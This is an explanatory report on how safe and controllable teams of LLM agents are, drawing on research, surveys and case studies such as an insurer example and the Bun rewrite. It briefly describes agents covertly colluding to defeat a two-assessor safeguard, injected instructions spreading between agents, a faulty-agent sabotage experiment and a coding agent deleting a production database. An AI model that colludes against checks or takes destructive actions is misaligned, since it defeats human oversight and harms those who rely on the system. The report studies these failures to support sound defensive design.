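# Safety and controllability of teams of LLM agents in complex tasks

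## What an agent team is and what it means to control one

A team of LLM agents consists of two or more software agents, each running on a large language model (LLM), that work on a common task and can affect what the others know or do. Organisations use these teams for work that is too long or too varied for one exchange with a chatbot, such as writing and testing software or handling a case from arrival to settlement. *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of hiring an employee, where the agent that processes the new hire has to coordinate with one that arranges computer access and another that sets up payroll.

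### The agent and its loop

A language model by itself takes in text and produces text. Developers turn it into an agent by adding ordinary software that runs it in a loop. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a report for the Australian government, divides the loop into three steps. The agent plans how to make progress on its task, acts through the tools available to it, and observes the outcome before repeating the loop. ("Plan" here means only that the model produces text that would count as planning if a person had written it.) The software that turns the model's text into actions, and the outcomes back into text, is called the harness. Further software, called the scaffold, gives the model particular tools and services, such as a memory. The harness may also contain checkpoints where a person has to approve an action, so some of the control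 over an agent sits outside the model.

An agent differs from a chatbot in having tools. With access to a file system, a browser or a payment service, it can carry out actions that a chatbot could only describe. *The Law of Stop* (2026), a legal article on halting such systems, ranks them by how freely they act. Systems at the bottom of the scale only propose actions for a person to approve. Those further up act on well-defined subtasks, or hand control back when they meet something unexpected, and those at the top run continuously, subject only to a human override.

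### The parts of a team

An insurer might use three agents to handle its claims. Reid and colleagues describe the first two, a triage agent that hands claims to an assessment agent, to illustrate how agents pass work on. The third, added here, is a payment agent. A policyholder reports water damage in her kitchen and asks for 4,000 dollars. The triage agent reads her form and invoice and extracts the claim number, policy number, incident date, amount and a list of supporting documents. The assessment agent looks up the policy, checks whether it covers the damage, compares the invoice with usual repair prices and decides how much to pay. The payment agent sends the money.

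Each agent has a role, which its developers write into its instructions. Agents can share a model, and the insurer could run all three of its agents on the same one. They are separate agents because each works from its own context (the text currently in front of the model) and because the output of one can change the behaviour of another. *SoK* (Yang, Xu and colleagues, 2026), a systematization of 197 works on the security of agent teams, also defines a team by interaction rather than by the number of models. By its test, a planner, a critic and a verifier that all operate inside a single participant are not a team.

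A team needs an orchestrator to divide the task, assign the parts and collect the results. For the insurer, a short program might be enough, since every claim takes the same route. In other teams, the orchestrator is itself an agent that starts other agents (sub-agents) as the work requires. Some commercial coding tools already do this, running several sub-agents in parallel on parts of a programming task.

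The triage agent passes the claim on through a handoff, which can be a message, either free text or a record with set fields. Agents also affect one another without messages, by reading and writing shared data. *Beyond Self-Talk* (Yan, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), a survey of how agents communicate, distinguishes message passing from the blackboard, a shared space where agents post information for others to read. The claims file that all three of the insurer's agents open is a channel of this kind, and so is any memory that persists from one claim to the next.

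Permissions determine what this communication can lead to. The triage agent has to read incoming mail and write to the claims file, and only the payment agent needs access to the bank account. But the triage agent can still influence what happens to the account, because what it writes reaches the payment agent through the assessment. According to Yang and colleagues, the impact of an attack likewise depends on both which agents the attacker can reach and the authority behind those agents.

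A team's topology is the pattern of which agents can communicate with each other. In a chain, like the insurer's, each agent passes its result to the next. A ring is a chain in which the last agent also passes its result back to the first. In a star, all agents communicate only with one central agent, often the orchestrator. A tree repeats the star at several levels. For example, ChatDev, a software-writing system that Yan and colleagues describe, has a designer, a coder and a tester under a senior agent. In a full network, every agent can communicate with every other, which suits debates where agents criticise one another's reasoning. Many designs mix these patterns, and the choice affects how well a team performs and how far a fault can spread.

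A chain of agents differs from a workflow, in which programmers fix the order of the model calls in code. If the insurer built a workflow, the first call could extract the fields, the second could compare them with the policy, and the third could draft the decision letter. Nothing the model wrote could add or skip a step. The insurer's team also goes through its stages in a fixed order, but within a stage the agent chooses its own steps. The assessment agent might look up a weather report, find that it contradicts the stated date, and search for another document. This freedom is the reason for using an agent, but it also means that nobody can list in advance everything the agent will do.

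### Safety and controllability

A team is safe to the extent that it avoids causing unacceptable harm, whether through error, attack or the agents' own misconduct. Which harms are unacceptable depends on how the team is used. An insurer can tolerate an agent that occasionally asks for a document already on file, but not one that sends money to strangers.

Controllability is the degree to which the responsible people can direct, limit, observe, correct and stop the team. At the insurer, staff direct the team by setting its work and changing it along the way, for example by moving storm claims to the front. They limit it with bounds that hold whatever the agents conclude, such as a ceiling of 5,000 dollars on any payment without a signature. To observe it, they need to see what the agents are doing in real time, in a form that a person can follow. They correct it by overturning a wrong assessment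 or repairing a false entry in the claims file. They stop it by halting all three agents, not just the one they are watching.

Published definitions of controllability differ slightly. Li, Feng and Sun (2026), in *Position*, require that people be able to reliably interrupt, override, redirect and constrain an AI system while it runs, and that the system keep its ordinary usefulness when nobody intervenes. Without the second requirement, a team that does nothing could count as controllable. ISO/IEC's technical specification *Controllability of automated artificial intelligence systems* (2024) gives more weight to observation and treats it together with the means of moving a system from one state to another. It also allows the controller to be a human or another external agent, so a program that blocks payments above the ceiling would count. *Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence (HCAI)*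 (2026) is stricter and reserves the final decision for people. The two positions are compatible as long as a person sets the ceiling and can change it.

Safety and controllability often go together, but a team can have either without the other.

Suppose the insurer's team has paid claims for six months without a serious error. By any ordinary measure it has been safe, though this owed a great deal to the claims that happened to come in. Its log contains only the sums paid, and the payment agent fetches a list each morning and works through it by itself, so switching off the orchestrator at noon changes nothing until the next day. If the insurer now learns that a repair firm has begun to send in forged invoices, nobody can find out which assessments relied on them, and the day's payments still go out.

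Or suppose that every payment waits for a day in a queue, where staff can read the reasons for it, change the amount or cancel it, and that one command halts all three agents. The controls work and the staff have time to use them. But the assessment agent relies on a price list that is four years out of date, and the reviewers check its figures against the same list. They approve one low settlement after another, and policyholders lose money even though the owners could have corrected the team at any moment.

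Experiments on real agents support the first half of this contrast. Li and colleagues found that existing safety training and guardrails reduced unsafe behaviour but often failed to keep people in control once a task was under way. They used deliberately high-risk tasks and agents built on one framework, OpenClaw, so their result shows that the gap exists but gives little indication of how often it would occur in ordinary deployments.

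People can also have formal control over a system without being able to exercise it. According to *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026), human intervention protects anyone only if the people responsible can tell that something is wrong, have time to act and have a practical way to halt or restrict the system. A reviewer who must approve four hundred payments before evening has the authority to refuse any of them, but too little time to find the one she should refuse. An organisation may also keep the power to shut a system down but have no acceptable way to operate without it, as would happen to an insurer that had laid off its claims staff. Control therefore depends on the whole arrangement around the agents, and adding a person to the chain is not enough to provide it.

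### How interaction bears on a failure

All of this would apply to one powerful agent as well as to three. A team adds interaction, and Reid and colleagues warned in 2025 that agents that are safe individually are not guaranteed to be safe as a group. It is also a mistake to attribute every failure in a team to interaction. Yang and colleagues distinguish four roles that interaction can play in a failure. They developed the distinction for security, but it applies equally well to ordinary mistakes.

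An inherited failure would happen in much the same way without the team. Suppose the triage agent misreads the handwritten date of some water damage as 17 May instead of 11 May. A single agent handling the whole claim would probably have misread it too.

Interaction amplifies a failure when the failure was possible without the team, but the team makes it more likely or gives it more reach, persistence, privilege or impact. Suppose one agent extracts the wrong date from a customer's insurance claim form and enters it in the claims file. The assessment agent receives only the extracted fields, so it accepts the date, notes that the policy lapsed on 15 May and rejects the claim. A single agent could have checked the form again. The wrong date also stays in the customer's record, where it could affect her next claim. The security literature describes a more dramatic case, in which malicious instructions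 enter through one agent and spread to others.

Some failures arise only when agents work together. The triage agent marks a claim "complete" once all the documents are in. The developers who wrote the payment agent's instructions thought "complete" meant assessed, so they told it to pay claims with that mark. Both agents follow their instructions, and the insurer pays claims that nobody has assessed. Testing either agent alone would not reveal the fault. Some of the attacks that Yang and colleagues review work on the same principle, using fragments of text that are harmless individually but harmful once the agents combine them.

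Finally, some failures can be defined only for a group, and collusion is the clearest example. Suppose the insurer requires two assessment agents to reach the same view independently before it pays any claim above 50,000 dollars. If the two covertly coordinate so that each approves whatever the other approves, the safeguard fails, even though either assessment may look sound on its own. The agents have lost their independence from each other, which is a property of the pair and can't be defined for a single agent.

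The remedy depends on the role that interaction played in the failure. A model that reads handwriting better would help with the wrong date, but the two meanings of "complete" call for a change in the handoff. Testers can identify the role of interaction only by comparing the original run with one in which they remove or vary the interaction. The comparison can also show that interaction helped, because, as Yang and colleagues note, the same architecture may raise or lower risk depending on the models, the roles and the property at stake. For example, an assessment agent with access to the original form, and instructions to check it, might well have caught the date that the triage agent got wrong.

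## Why safety and control are said to hold back deployment

Building a team like the insurer's no longer takes much technical skill, since suppliers sell ready-made agents. Reid and colleagues conclude in their 2026 report that anyone can deploy agents. They think an organisation should do so only if it is ready to govern them and can find uses where the reward justifies the risk. They also claim that approval problems already keep many systems out of use. If they are right, an organisation that wants to use agent teams may gain more from better controls than from a better model.

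### The problem of approving a team

Someone at the insurer, such as a risk officer, has to approve the claims team before it handles real money. The officer could test the three agents one at a time, but good results wouldn't show that the team is safe. The team that paid unassessed claims because two agents interpreted "complete" differently would pass every one of those tests. Hu, Dong and colleagues (2025), in *Stop Reducing Responsibility in LLM-Powered Multi-Agent Systems to Local Alignment*, add that the result can depend on which agent goes first. Two planning agents may settle on one strategy if the first makes the opening proposal and on another if the second does, even from identical starting conditions. The usual ethical checks, such as filters for toxic language, score each agent's output separately, so they miss cases where every agent does its own part well but the joint result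 is bad. Hu and colleagues argue a position and don't measure how often this happens.

She might accept that uncertainty if staff could catch the failures as they occurred. But agents act so quickly that a failure can spread through a team before anyone intervenes. Many agents may also run from one specification and share its flaws, whereas a department of human assessors is unlikely to start making the same mistake all at once. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, backed by more than thirty countries, supports this part of the argument. According to Reid and colleagues' summary, it finds that agent failures pose distinctive risks because people have fewer opportunities to step in, and that interaction between agents adds further risks. However, serious risks do not necessarily stop anyone from deploying agents.

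Risk can lead to refusal because conventional risk management requires an assessment of each new activity before it starts, including a full list of what the activity involves. The officer can write that list for the payment agent. The agent sends money to policyholders, up to 5,000 dollars without a signature, and she can work out what happens if it sends too much or pays the wrong person. The list would be much harder to write for a general-purpose team with email, a browser and the company's files. Even if the team had only twenty possible actions, a ten-step run could go about ten trillion ways (20 to the power of 10), and the same request might take a different route the next day. Reid and colleagues argue that assessors won't authorise behaviour they can neither characterise nor guarantee, and that many systems therefore "never progress past the experimentation phase".

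No employer can list everything a new clerk will do either, so employers rely on references, a probation period and the threat of dismissal. Reid and colleagues consider whether agents could similarly build up a record over time, as an apprentice does, but they point out that nobody can punish an agent or hold it accountable. The record would also lose some of its value whenever the insurer changed a model or added an agent, because the team would no longer be the one that earned it. They also suggest approving each plan the agents produce rather than the agents themselves. The officer would then have something definite to assess, but far more to read.

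### What the consulted firms were doing

In mid-2026, Reid and colleagues at the Gradient Institute found that deliberate coordination between agents was rare. The institute had consulted people from online marketplaces, insurers, financial services firms and startups that sell agents. A firm might have many agents, each assisting a different employee, but these interacted only by chance, in a shared document, calendar or codebase. The institute found no organisation that had deliberately connected agents across several business functions. Programming was the exception, because some coding tools run sub-agents in parallel.

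Agents that dealt with the public worked within tight limits. They turned submitted documents into structured records, or answered customers' questions from a handbook and refused when they found no source. Some of these systems contained several agents, such as a router that passed each question to a specialist. But the router passed each question on only once, along with the whole original request, and often only one agent was active at a time, so there were few opportunities for failures that arise from interaction between agents.

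These consultations provide only weak statistical evidence. Reid and colleagues thank ten people for advice on industry practice but give no counts of firms or answers, and they present the result as a snapshot of a fast-moving market. Insurance and finance are also sectors where one would expect caution. The claim about systems that never leave the experimental stage comes from a later discussion of open problems, not from the consultation findings, and Reid and colleagues offer it as their own judgement, without figures.

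The claim that assessors block teams is also in some tension with how rare teams are. If hardly anyone builds teams on purpose, assessors can't have refused very many. They may have refused single agents with broad powers, or firms may have dropped the idea before building anything, but the consultations do not show which. The consultations better support a weaker claim, that firms worried about their reputation or their regulator do deploy agents but limit what those agents may do. If so, the loss from weak controls is the work that the agents could have done with more freedom, which is harder to count than cancelled projects.

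Unlike firms, consumers can adopt agents without a risk officer's approval. OpenClaw, an open-source agent that pursues open-ended requests with wide freedom, appeared in January 2026 and quickly became the fastest-growing project on the software development site GitHub. This fits the view that approval slows firms down, although a private user also has less to lose than an insurer. Startups are evidence against this view. They tolerate more risk and could design their whole business around autonomous agents, yet most of those known to Reid and colleagues supply tightly scoped agents. Perhaps their customers' risk officers insist on it, or perhaps nobody has found a good use for freer agents.

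### How widely organisations use agents

*The state of AI in 2026* (Tinkoff, Van der Veken and colleagues, 2026) reports a survey of 1,719 people that the consultancy McKinsey carried out in May and June. Among respondents from organisations with revenues of at least $1 billion, 40 percent said their organisation was scaling agents in at least one business function, up from 27 percent a year earlier. Another third said their organisation was still experimenting with or piloting agents, down from 43 percent. In smaller organisations, the share scaling agents barely changed, at 22 percent.

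Large firms increased their use of agents faster than small ones. If risk assessment were stopping agents in general, large firms would presumably be affected most, because they are the most likely to have a formal approval process. They also have more money and engineers, so approval may still have slowed them, but it has not prevented a rapid increase.

The survey can't show whether approval holds back teams of agents in particular. It defines an agent as any system based on a foundation model that can plan and carry out several steps of a workflow by itself, so a single assistant counts the same as a team of sixty. The answers are self-reported, and a firm that is scaling agents in one function may have none anywhere else. The main findings include a figure for cost as a constraint but none for projects that assessors rejected.

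### Rival explanations

A sceptic could accept all these facts and still argue that the obstacle may be unreliable models rather than a lack of control. The models fabricate answers, lose track of long tasks and respond differently to small changes in wording. Small errors also accumulate over long tasks. An agent that gets each step right 98 percent of the time will complete fifty steps without an error only about 36 percent of the time, if the errors are independent and nothing catches them. On this view, the risk officer is right to refuse and will sign once the models improve.

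AI systems are improving quickly. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that on CORE-Bench, which tests whether a model can reproduce a published paper's results by rerunning its analysis, AI systems succeeded about 20 percent of the time in 2024 and had almost solved the benchmark fifteen months later. Success on a benchmark differs from doing the same job correctly every day, so the sceptic can reply that reliability still lags. The harder problem for this explanation is that some failures, such as the mix-up over "complete", can happen even when the agents are reliable. Better models would remove many of the officer's reasons to refuse, but she would still have to test the team.

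Poor engineering is another possible reason deployment is held back. Reid and colleagues cite GitHub's own engineers, who blamed unreliable free-text handoffs on missing structure rather than on the models' capability. They add that mature standards already exist for linking each agent to a named, accountable owner. Hu and colleagues reviewed examples from ten fields, from software development to financial trading, and judged that none had adequate safeguards against attack and only three had even a limited way of handling uncertainty. If these examples are typical, assessors have good reason to hesitate. This explanation largely overlaps with the one based on safety and control, because engineers build the controls. But if poor engineering were the whole explanation, a careful firm could deploy a broad, general-purpose team today. Reid and colleagues doubt this, because nobody yet has a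 satisfactory method for testing such a team as a whole, and the number of situations to test grows steeply with each agent added.

Cost also limits deployment, though apparently at a later stage. One in five respondents told McKinsey that operating costs had limited their organisation's use of AI, but only about one in ten said this of agents in particular. The organisations that attribute the largest profits to AI reported cost limits on their coding agents about three times as often as the rest, and they also scale such agents twice as often. Firms face large bills for coding agents only after they start using them, so cost probably better explains why some deployments stop growing than why others never start.

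The lack of good uses seems the strongest rival explanation. Even the insurer could probably handle most of its claims with a fixed workflow. Reid and colleagues themselves say it isn't clear what viable uses exist for highly autonomous agents that deal with the public. The survey also gives some reason to doubt that wider use brings quick returns. The share of respondents who credited AI with any effect on their organisation's operating profit stayed at 37 percent, even as more of them scaled up its use. Tara Balakrishnan, who co-wrote the survey, thinks organisations are increasingly limited by their ability to absorb change, because they have to redesign whole processes and people's roles to get the gains. An insurer with perfect control over its agents could still see no reason to reorganise its claims department around them.

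These explanations are hard to separate with the available evidence, partly because they interact. Better controls let a firm use a less reliable model, and a more valuable application would justify paying for better controls. Looking at a field where teams of agents are already at work helps.

### Teams that write code

Bun is a widely used program for running JavaScript software. Its creator, Jarred Sumner, wrote it in Zig, a programming language that leaves memory management to the programmer, and memory mistakes kept causing leaks and crashes. In May 2026 he used agents to translate its 535,496 lines into Rust, whose compiler rejects many such mistakes. He estimated that a small team of engineers would have needed a full year. Sumner (2026) reports in *Rewriting Bun in Rust* that the agents did it in 11 days.

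Before translating anything, Sumner spent about three hours working out with the model how to express Zig's patterns in Rust, and had agents write this up as a guide. He tried the method on three files before starting on all 1,448. For each file, one agent wrote the Rust version and two others looked for faults. The reviewers saw the change but not the writer's reasoning, and had instructions to assume the code was wrong. Another agent then made the corrections. Sumner calls the loops that ran these steps "workflows", but each agent decided how to do its own part, so the system was a team of agents orchestrated by a program. He eventually had 64 agents working across four copies of the code.

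The first full run went wrong in about two minutes. All the agents were working in the same copy of the code. One ran a command that sets unfinished changes aside, another ran the command that restores them, and then an agent ran a command that discards them. A programmer working alone can use any of these commands safely. The failure came from the agents' interaction, so a test of one agent would miss it. Sumner changed the instructions to forbid the commands.

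At its peak the team of agents wrote about 1,300 lines a minute, but none of the code worked at first. According to The Pragmatic Engineer's *What can we learn from Bun’s rapid Rust rewrite with AI?*, the agents then took about twelve hours to fix some 1,600 compiler errors. Next they worked through Bun's existing tests, which contain about a million checks. The tests are written in TypeScript, a language that Bun runs, so they applied equally to the old and new versions.

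Sumner has a stake in the project, since Anthropic bought Bun in December 2025, he works there, and he used one of its unreleased models. However, an outside programmer, Simon Willison, has checked one of his claims, that Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool, has run on the Rust version since a release of 17 June. Willison (2026) reports that his own installation contained the number of a Bun version that had not yet had a general release, and the names of 563 Rust source files. This is good evidence that the team's work is in everyday use, but it reveals little about how many faults remain.

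So safety and control do not hold back every large team. The Bun team also had a task that made approval unusually easy. The new program had to behave like the old one, so a reviewer could check whether it passed the tests without predicting what 64 agents would do. Reid and colleagues regard software as an exception for much the same reason. Programs can verify the output and errors show up quickly, which makes code easier both to check and to train models on. They contrast it with law, where only a qualified practitioner can judge the work. Agents are therefore both more reliable at coding and easier to check, so the success of coding teams can't show which of the two matters more.

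Few tasks are as easy to check as this one, even in programming. A team that writes a new product has no old version to compare it with, and someone has to decide what the tests should check. The insurer's work is even harder to check. A program can confirm that a policy was in force on the day of the damage and that a payment is below the limit, but no test suite can determine whether the payment for a ruined kitchen is fair.

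Tests of the finished code also reveal little about what the agents did while writing it. Reid and colleagues mention a coding agent from the company Replit that deleted a live production database, and checking the agent's code would not have brought the data back. Sumner had safeguards besides tests. For most of the 11 days he watched the agents, read their output and changed the loops when something went wrong. The agents worked on copies, so he could have discarded the entire attempt before it reached any users. The payment agent's mistakes, by contrast, take effect outside the company as soon as it makes them. For a team like the insurer's, being able to undo an action may matter as much as being able to check it.

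Coding agents have meanwhile spread well beyond Bun. According to Anthropic, the share of GitHub projects that coding agents work on has more than doubled since late 2025. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* reports that Claude Code makes 2.6 million commits a week, or 4.5 percent of all public commits on GitHub. Neither figure separates teams from single agents. The same article reports that human review has become the constraint as Claude writes more of Anthropic's code. The speed of human review is thus a problem even where programs can check much of the work, but there it limits how much code gets through and has not kept the agents out of use.

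## Deciding whether to use a team and how to arrange it

A team makes most sense when a task splits into parts that don't have to wait for each other. Sumner's agents, for example, could translate Bun's files at the same time. An insurance claim is harder to divide, because the insurer needs to know whether the policy covers the damage before it can decide how much to pay for a repair, and it has to decide that before it can send the money. Whether to use a team also depends on whether anyone can check the results and how serious a mistake would be.

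### A workflow, one agent or a team

When developers know the steps in advance, as they do for most small water-damage claims, a workflow is usually enough. The risk officer can also list everything a workflow might do.

A single agent is more useful when each step depends on what the previous one found, as when the weather report contradicts the date on a form. It also keeps everything it has read in one context, so it still has the original form when it judges the policy. With a single agent, the insurer has only one log to read and one process to stop.

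A team is worth considering for an insurance claim such as one for a fire that closes a hotel. One agent could go through three years of accounts to estimate the lost income while another compares builders' quotes and a third reads the fire investigators' findings. The agents need little from each other until the end, and there may be too many documents for one agent to keep track of.

Even then, the insurer has to check the work. If a program can do this, as Bun's tests did, the insurer can run many agents at once and throw away what fails. If only an experienced adjuster can tell a good estimate from a bad one, every extra agent gives her more to read. Some errors in a claim are also more serious than others, since the insurer can correct a draft estimate more easily than a payment. It could therefore let agents investigate the fire but leave the payment to a fixed workflow.

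### Reliability over many steps

Suppose the hotel claim takes 20 steps, each of which depends on the one before, and an agent gets each step right 98 percent of the time. The chance that all 20 succeed is 0.98 to the power of 20, or about 67 percent. If a checker catches and repairs 80 percent of the errors after each step, the error rate per step falls from 2 percent to 0.4 percent, and the chance that all 20 succeed rises to about 92 percent.

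Both results assume that errors are independent, meaning that a mistake at one step doesn't change the chance of a mistake at another. The second also assumes that the checker is equally good at every step. A checker that runs on the same model as the agent may miss the same things. If it caught only 40 percent of the errors, the claim would succeed about 79 percent of the time. If it caught 80 percent of the errors but also introduced an error into one correct step in a hundred, the success rate would fall from 92 percent to about 76 percent.

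By the same arithmetic, dividing a chain of dependent steps among several agents lowers the chance of success by itself. Splitting the 20 steps between three agents adds two handoffs, and if these also succeed 98 percent of the time, the chance of success without checking drops from 67 to 64 percent. To do better than a single agent, the team has to gain more than that from specialisation or checking.

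### Better results or just more computing

*How we built our multi-agent research system* (Anthropic, 2025) describes the best-known success for a team. A lead agent running Claude Opus 4 planned the research and started sub-agents, running the smaller Claude Sonnet 4, to search in parallel. On Anthropic's internal test, this team outperformed a single Opus 4 agent by 90.2 percent. One question asked for every board member of the information technology companies in the S&P 500. The team found the answers by dividing the companies among its sub-agents, while the single agent failed with slow, sequential searches.

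The team also used far more tokens, the fragments of text that models process and customers pay for. According to Anthropic, single agents typically used about four times as many tokens as a chat, and teams about fifteen times as many, so a team used nearly four times as many as a single agent. Token use alone explained 80 percent of the variation in performance on BrowseComp, a test of finding obscure information on the web. The team may therefore have performed better largely because it used more tokens, and Anthropic did not report how a single agent would have performed with the same token budget.

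*Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning* (2026) did equalise the budget, by fixing the number of "thinking" tokens, which a model spends on reasoning before it answers. It tested five team designs, including debate and parallel subtasks, with models from three families, on questions that require facts from several documents. One agent matched or beat the teams unless its ability to use its context had deteriorated past a certain point. The paper concludes that extra computing and differences in context explain many of the reported gains from teams. Answering questions is a narrower job than handling a claim, but the exception is relevant to the hotel fire, where one agent might lose track of the documents.

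In 2025, Anthropic said teams were a poor fit for work in which the agents depend heavily on each other or all need the same context, and gave most coding as an example. Eleven months later, Sumner's agents successfully translated Bun. Models had improved by then, but the task was also unusually easy to divide, so his success doesn't really contradict the advice.

### Where teams win and lose

In the broadest controlled comparison, *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025) tested 260 combinations of model, arrangement and task, using nine models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. They kept the tools and instructions the same and changed how the agents worked together.

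Each model worked alone and in four kinds of team. The teams generally had three agents, plus an orchestrator if the design called for one. In an isolated team, the agents had no contact, and an aggregator joined their answers without comparing them. In a star, an orchestrator assigned the work and reviewed the results. In a full network, the agents debated for three rounds. A hybrid was a star in which the sub-agents also had some direct contact with each other.

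The table shows how often a single agent succeeded on each of the six tasks, and how much a star or an isolated team changed that rate in relative terms.

| Task | Success of one agent | Change with a star | Change with an isolated team |
|---|---|---|---|
| Financial analysis | 34.9% | +80.8% | +57% |
| Web research | 31.8% | +0.2% | −35% |
| Office tasks | 62.9% | −1.2% | −11% |
| Repairing software | 52.2% | −3.1% | −14.9% |
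| Command-line tasks | 34.4% | −19.2% | +1.7% |
| Planning in Minecraft | 56.8% | −50.3% | −70.0% |

On financial analysis, the star arrangement raised success from 34.9 to 63.1 percent. The full network did nearly as well there and was the best for web research (up 9.2 percent) and office tasks (up 5.6 percent). Every team did worse than a single agent on planning and software repair. The average change over all tasks and teams was −0.3 percent, so there is no reason to expect better or worse results from a system just because it is a team.

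The traces from the two extreme tasks help explain the difference. To make a stone wall in Minecraft, a single agent looked up the recipe, moved the stone into place and crafted the wall, in three turns. In the star team, one agent was assigned the recipe and another the inventory, but the look-up was instant and every agent could already see the inventory, so only the third agent's work was necessary. For a question about a merger, one agent could follow the regulatory news while others read company filings and assessed the effect on operations. Ordinary insurance claims look more like the wall task, while the hotel fire looks more like the merger question.

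Kim and colleagues say they gave teams and single agents the same total budget, about 4,800 reasoning tokens per trial on average. But their settings limit a single agent to 10 iterations, while the three sub-agents in a star could run up to 45 in total (three each per round, for up to five rounds). If the budgets weren't equal, the difference probably favoured the teams, so the results where teams did worse are more convincing than those where they did better. The results for software repair and command-line work are also rough because each is based on only 20 tasks.

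Kim and colleagues derive a rule of thumb from these results that adding agents tends to help little or make results worse once a single agent succeeds more than about 45 percent of the time. They call this their most robust finding, and it held in 15 of the 16 model and task pairs they checked in software repair and command-line work. The exact threshold has weaker statistical support. It comes from an interaction between single-agent success and team size that is no longer significant (p = 0.105) when the analysis accounts for similarities among results from the same benchmark. Office tasks are also an exception, since the full network improved results there even though one agent already succeeded 63 percent of the time. The 45 percent figure is therefore better treated as a reason to test one agent thoroughly than as a cut-off.

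They also tried three newer models on the web research task. GPT-5.2 scored 45 percent alone and 48 in its best team, while Gemini 3.0 Pro rose from 36 to 50 and Gemini 3.0 Flash from 34 to 48. Again, the models that did worse alone gained more. But the formula for choosing an arrangement did not work well for these models. It had picked the best arrangement for 87 percent of the configurations that Kim and colleagues held back for testing. For the new models it picked the hybrid every time, though the star and the full network each did at least as well as the hybrid with all three.

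This check covered one task, and newer models have since surpassed the ones it used. Better models could let one agent do today's tasks without a team, but they could also make it feasible to take on larger tasks that divide well among agents. An organisation therefore has to repeat the comparison when it changes models.

*Does Multi-Agent Collaboration Pay When Agents Serve Users?* (2026) argues that earlier scaling principles came from tests without a user. This is another gap that matters to the insurer, whose agents deal with policyholders. For agents that serve users, the paper argues that anyone proposing a team should have to show that it helps.

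### What happens to an error inside a team

Kim and colleagues report that isolated teams amplified errors 17.2 times, full networks 7.8, hybrids 5.1 and stars 4.4. These figures are estimates, based on the tokens in the traces, of how much extra work coordination failures cause. They are not ratios of failure rates, because a team can't fail seventeen times as often as an agent that already fails half the time. The measure is an odd fit for isolated teams, whose agents don't coordinate at all, so the exact value for those teams deserves some suspicion.

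When the researchers compared failed tasks instead, teams failed only about 1.1 to 1.3 times as often as one agent. In software repair, for example, a single agent failed on 47.8 percent of tasks and an isolated team on 55.6 percent, about 1.16 times as often. The amplification figures also did not predict success by themselves once the researchers accounted for other features of the teams. The figures support the idea that reviewing work before combining it limits the spread of errors, but they can't be used to estimate how many more claims an insurer would get wrong.

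*On the Resilience of LLM-Based Multi-Agent Collaboration with Faulty Agents* (Huang, Zhou and colleagues, 2024) measured how much performance six existing systems lost when one agent was faulty. Two were chains, two were full networks, which the paper calls flat teams, and two were hierarchies, in which one agent stands above others that also communicate among themselves. The researchers made one agent faulty at a time, either by rewriting its instructions so that it introduced subtle mistakes or by altering its messages on the way to the others. The tasks were writing short programs, solving trick arithmetic problems, translating sentences and judging chatbot answers.

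On average, the hierarchies lost 5.5 percent of their performance, the flat teams 10.5 percent and the chains 23.7 percent. The paper's conclusion gives larger losses for the hierarchies, 12.1 and 9.2 percent for the two kinds of sabotage, and doesn't explain the difference. The ranking is more reliable because it held for both kinds of sabotage and both models (GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o). Huang and colleagues think the hierarchies did well because the agent at the top saw several versions of an answer. If so, a chain with two independent assessors and someone to compare their work might get much of the same benefit. There were only two systems of each shape, so differences in their instructions and roles could also explain part of the gap.

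The task mattered about as much as the team's structure. Performance fell most in programming, by 22.6 percent, and least in translation, by 4.7 percent. One wrong line can break a program, while a translation with a slightly worse sentence is still partly useful. Sabotage sometimes improved the result, because an obvious planted error could make the other agents send the work back, and the faulty agent then fixed an older mistake along with the planted one.

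The researchers also tested two remedies on the weaker shapes: telling every agent to challenge the work it received, and adding an inspector that read and corrected all messages. In a chain of three agents writing code, rewriting the coder's instructions cut success from 76.2 to 43.3 percent. Challenges raised success to 70.7 percent, the inspector raised it to 74.4, and using both raised it to 75.0, which recovered 96.4 percent of the loss. When the researchers altered messages instead, success fell to 40.9 percent, and using both remedies raised it to 73.8.

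These simple additions produced large recoveries. But the programs were short, so an inspector could see most of what it needed, and there was never more than one faulty agent. The models are also several generations old. An inspector reading the insurer's messages would have more trouble finding a mistake in a document that nobody had passed on. Huang and colleagues also found that adding a comment that a bug had been corrected could get faulty code accepted in all six systems. A checker therefore needs access to the work itself, not just another agent's account of it.

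### How many agents

Adding agents to a team increases the number of messages as well as the number of workers. Kim and colleagues tested one to nine agents with two of Google's models. The weaker model did best with seven agents, while the stronger model, in a star arrangement, gained less and less beyond five. The number of turns also rose faster than the number of agents. One agent took about seven turns on a task, and the researchers' curve, extrapolated to a team of ten, predicts about 157.

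*When the Mythical Man-Month Meets Agentic Web Systems* (2026) reports that when teams of agents built applications, token use per agent was lowest with about eight agents, though total use kept rising as the team grew. This doesn't show that teams of eight built the best applications, because token use doesn't measure quality.

An organisation can get a more relevant answer from its own cases. *The Ringelmann Effect in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026) offers a way to estimate from a small pilot how many agents contribute independent evidence, based on how much their answers differ and how often they are right or wrong on the same questions. A positive value of β, one of the method's two parameters, indicates that further agents still add evidence, while a value near zero indicates that the team has reached a ceiling. Before paying for ten assessment agents, the insurer could run a few on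 old claims and see whether they all get the same ones wrong.

### Choosing the arrangement

A topology specifies who may message whom, which is only part of how a team works. *Coordination as an Architectural Layer for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (Nechepurenko and Shuvalov, 2026) proposes treating coordination as a separate layer of the design, which developers can change without changing the agents or the information they receive. Besides the agents and the topology, the design has to specify who decides what, when the agents act, how their outputs are combined, when the work ends and what happens if an agent fails.

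To test the idea, they ran five arrangements of one model, Claude Opus 4.6, on 100 yes-or-no questions from the prediction market Polymarket. The agents had the same tools and could not search the web. The Brier score in the table is the average squared gap between the forecast probability and the outcome (one for yes, zero for no). Lower scores are better, and always answering 50 percent would score 0.25.

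| Arrangement | Brier score | Cost per question |
|---|---|---|
| Chain of three stages | 0.153 | $0.36 |
| Separate forecasts, averaged | 0.159 | $0.10 |
| Orchestrator with specialists | 0.162 | $0.31 |
| Debate | 0.170 | $0.23 |
| Discussion until agreement | 0.181 | $0.10 |

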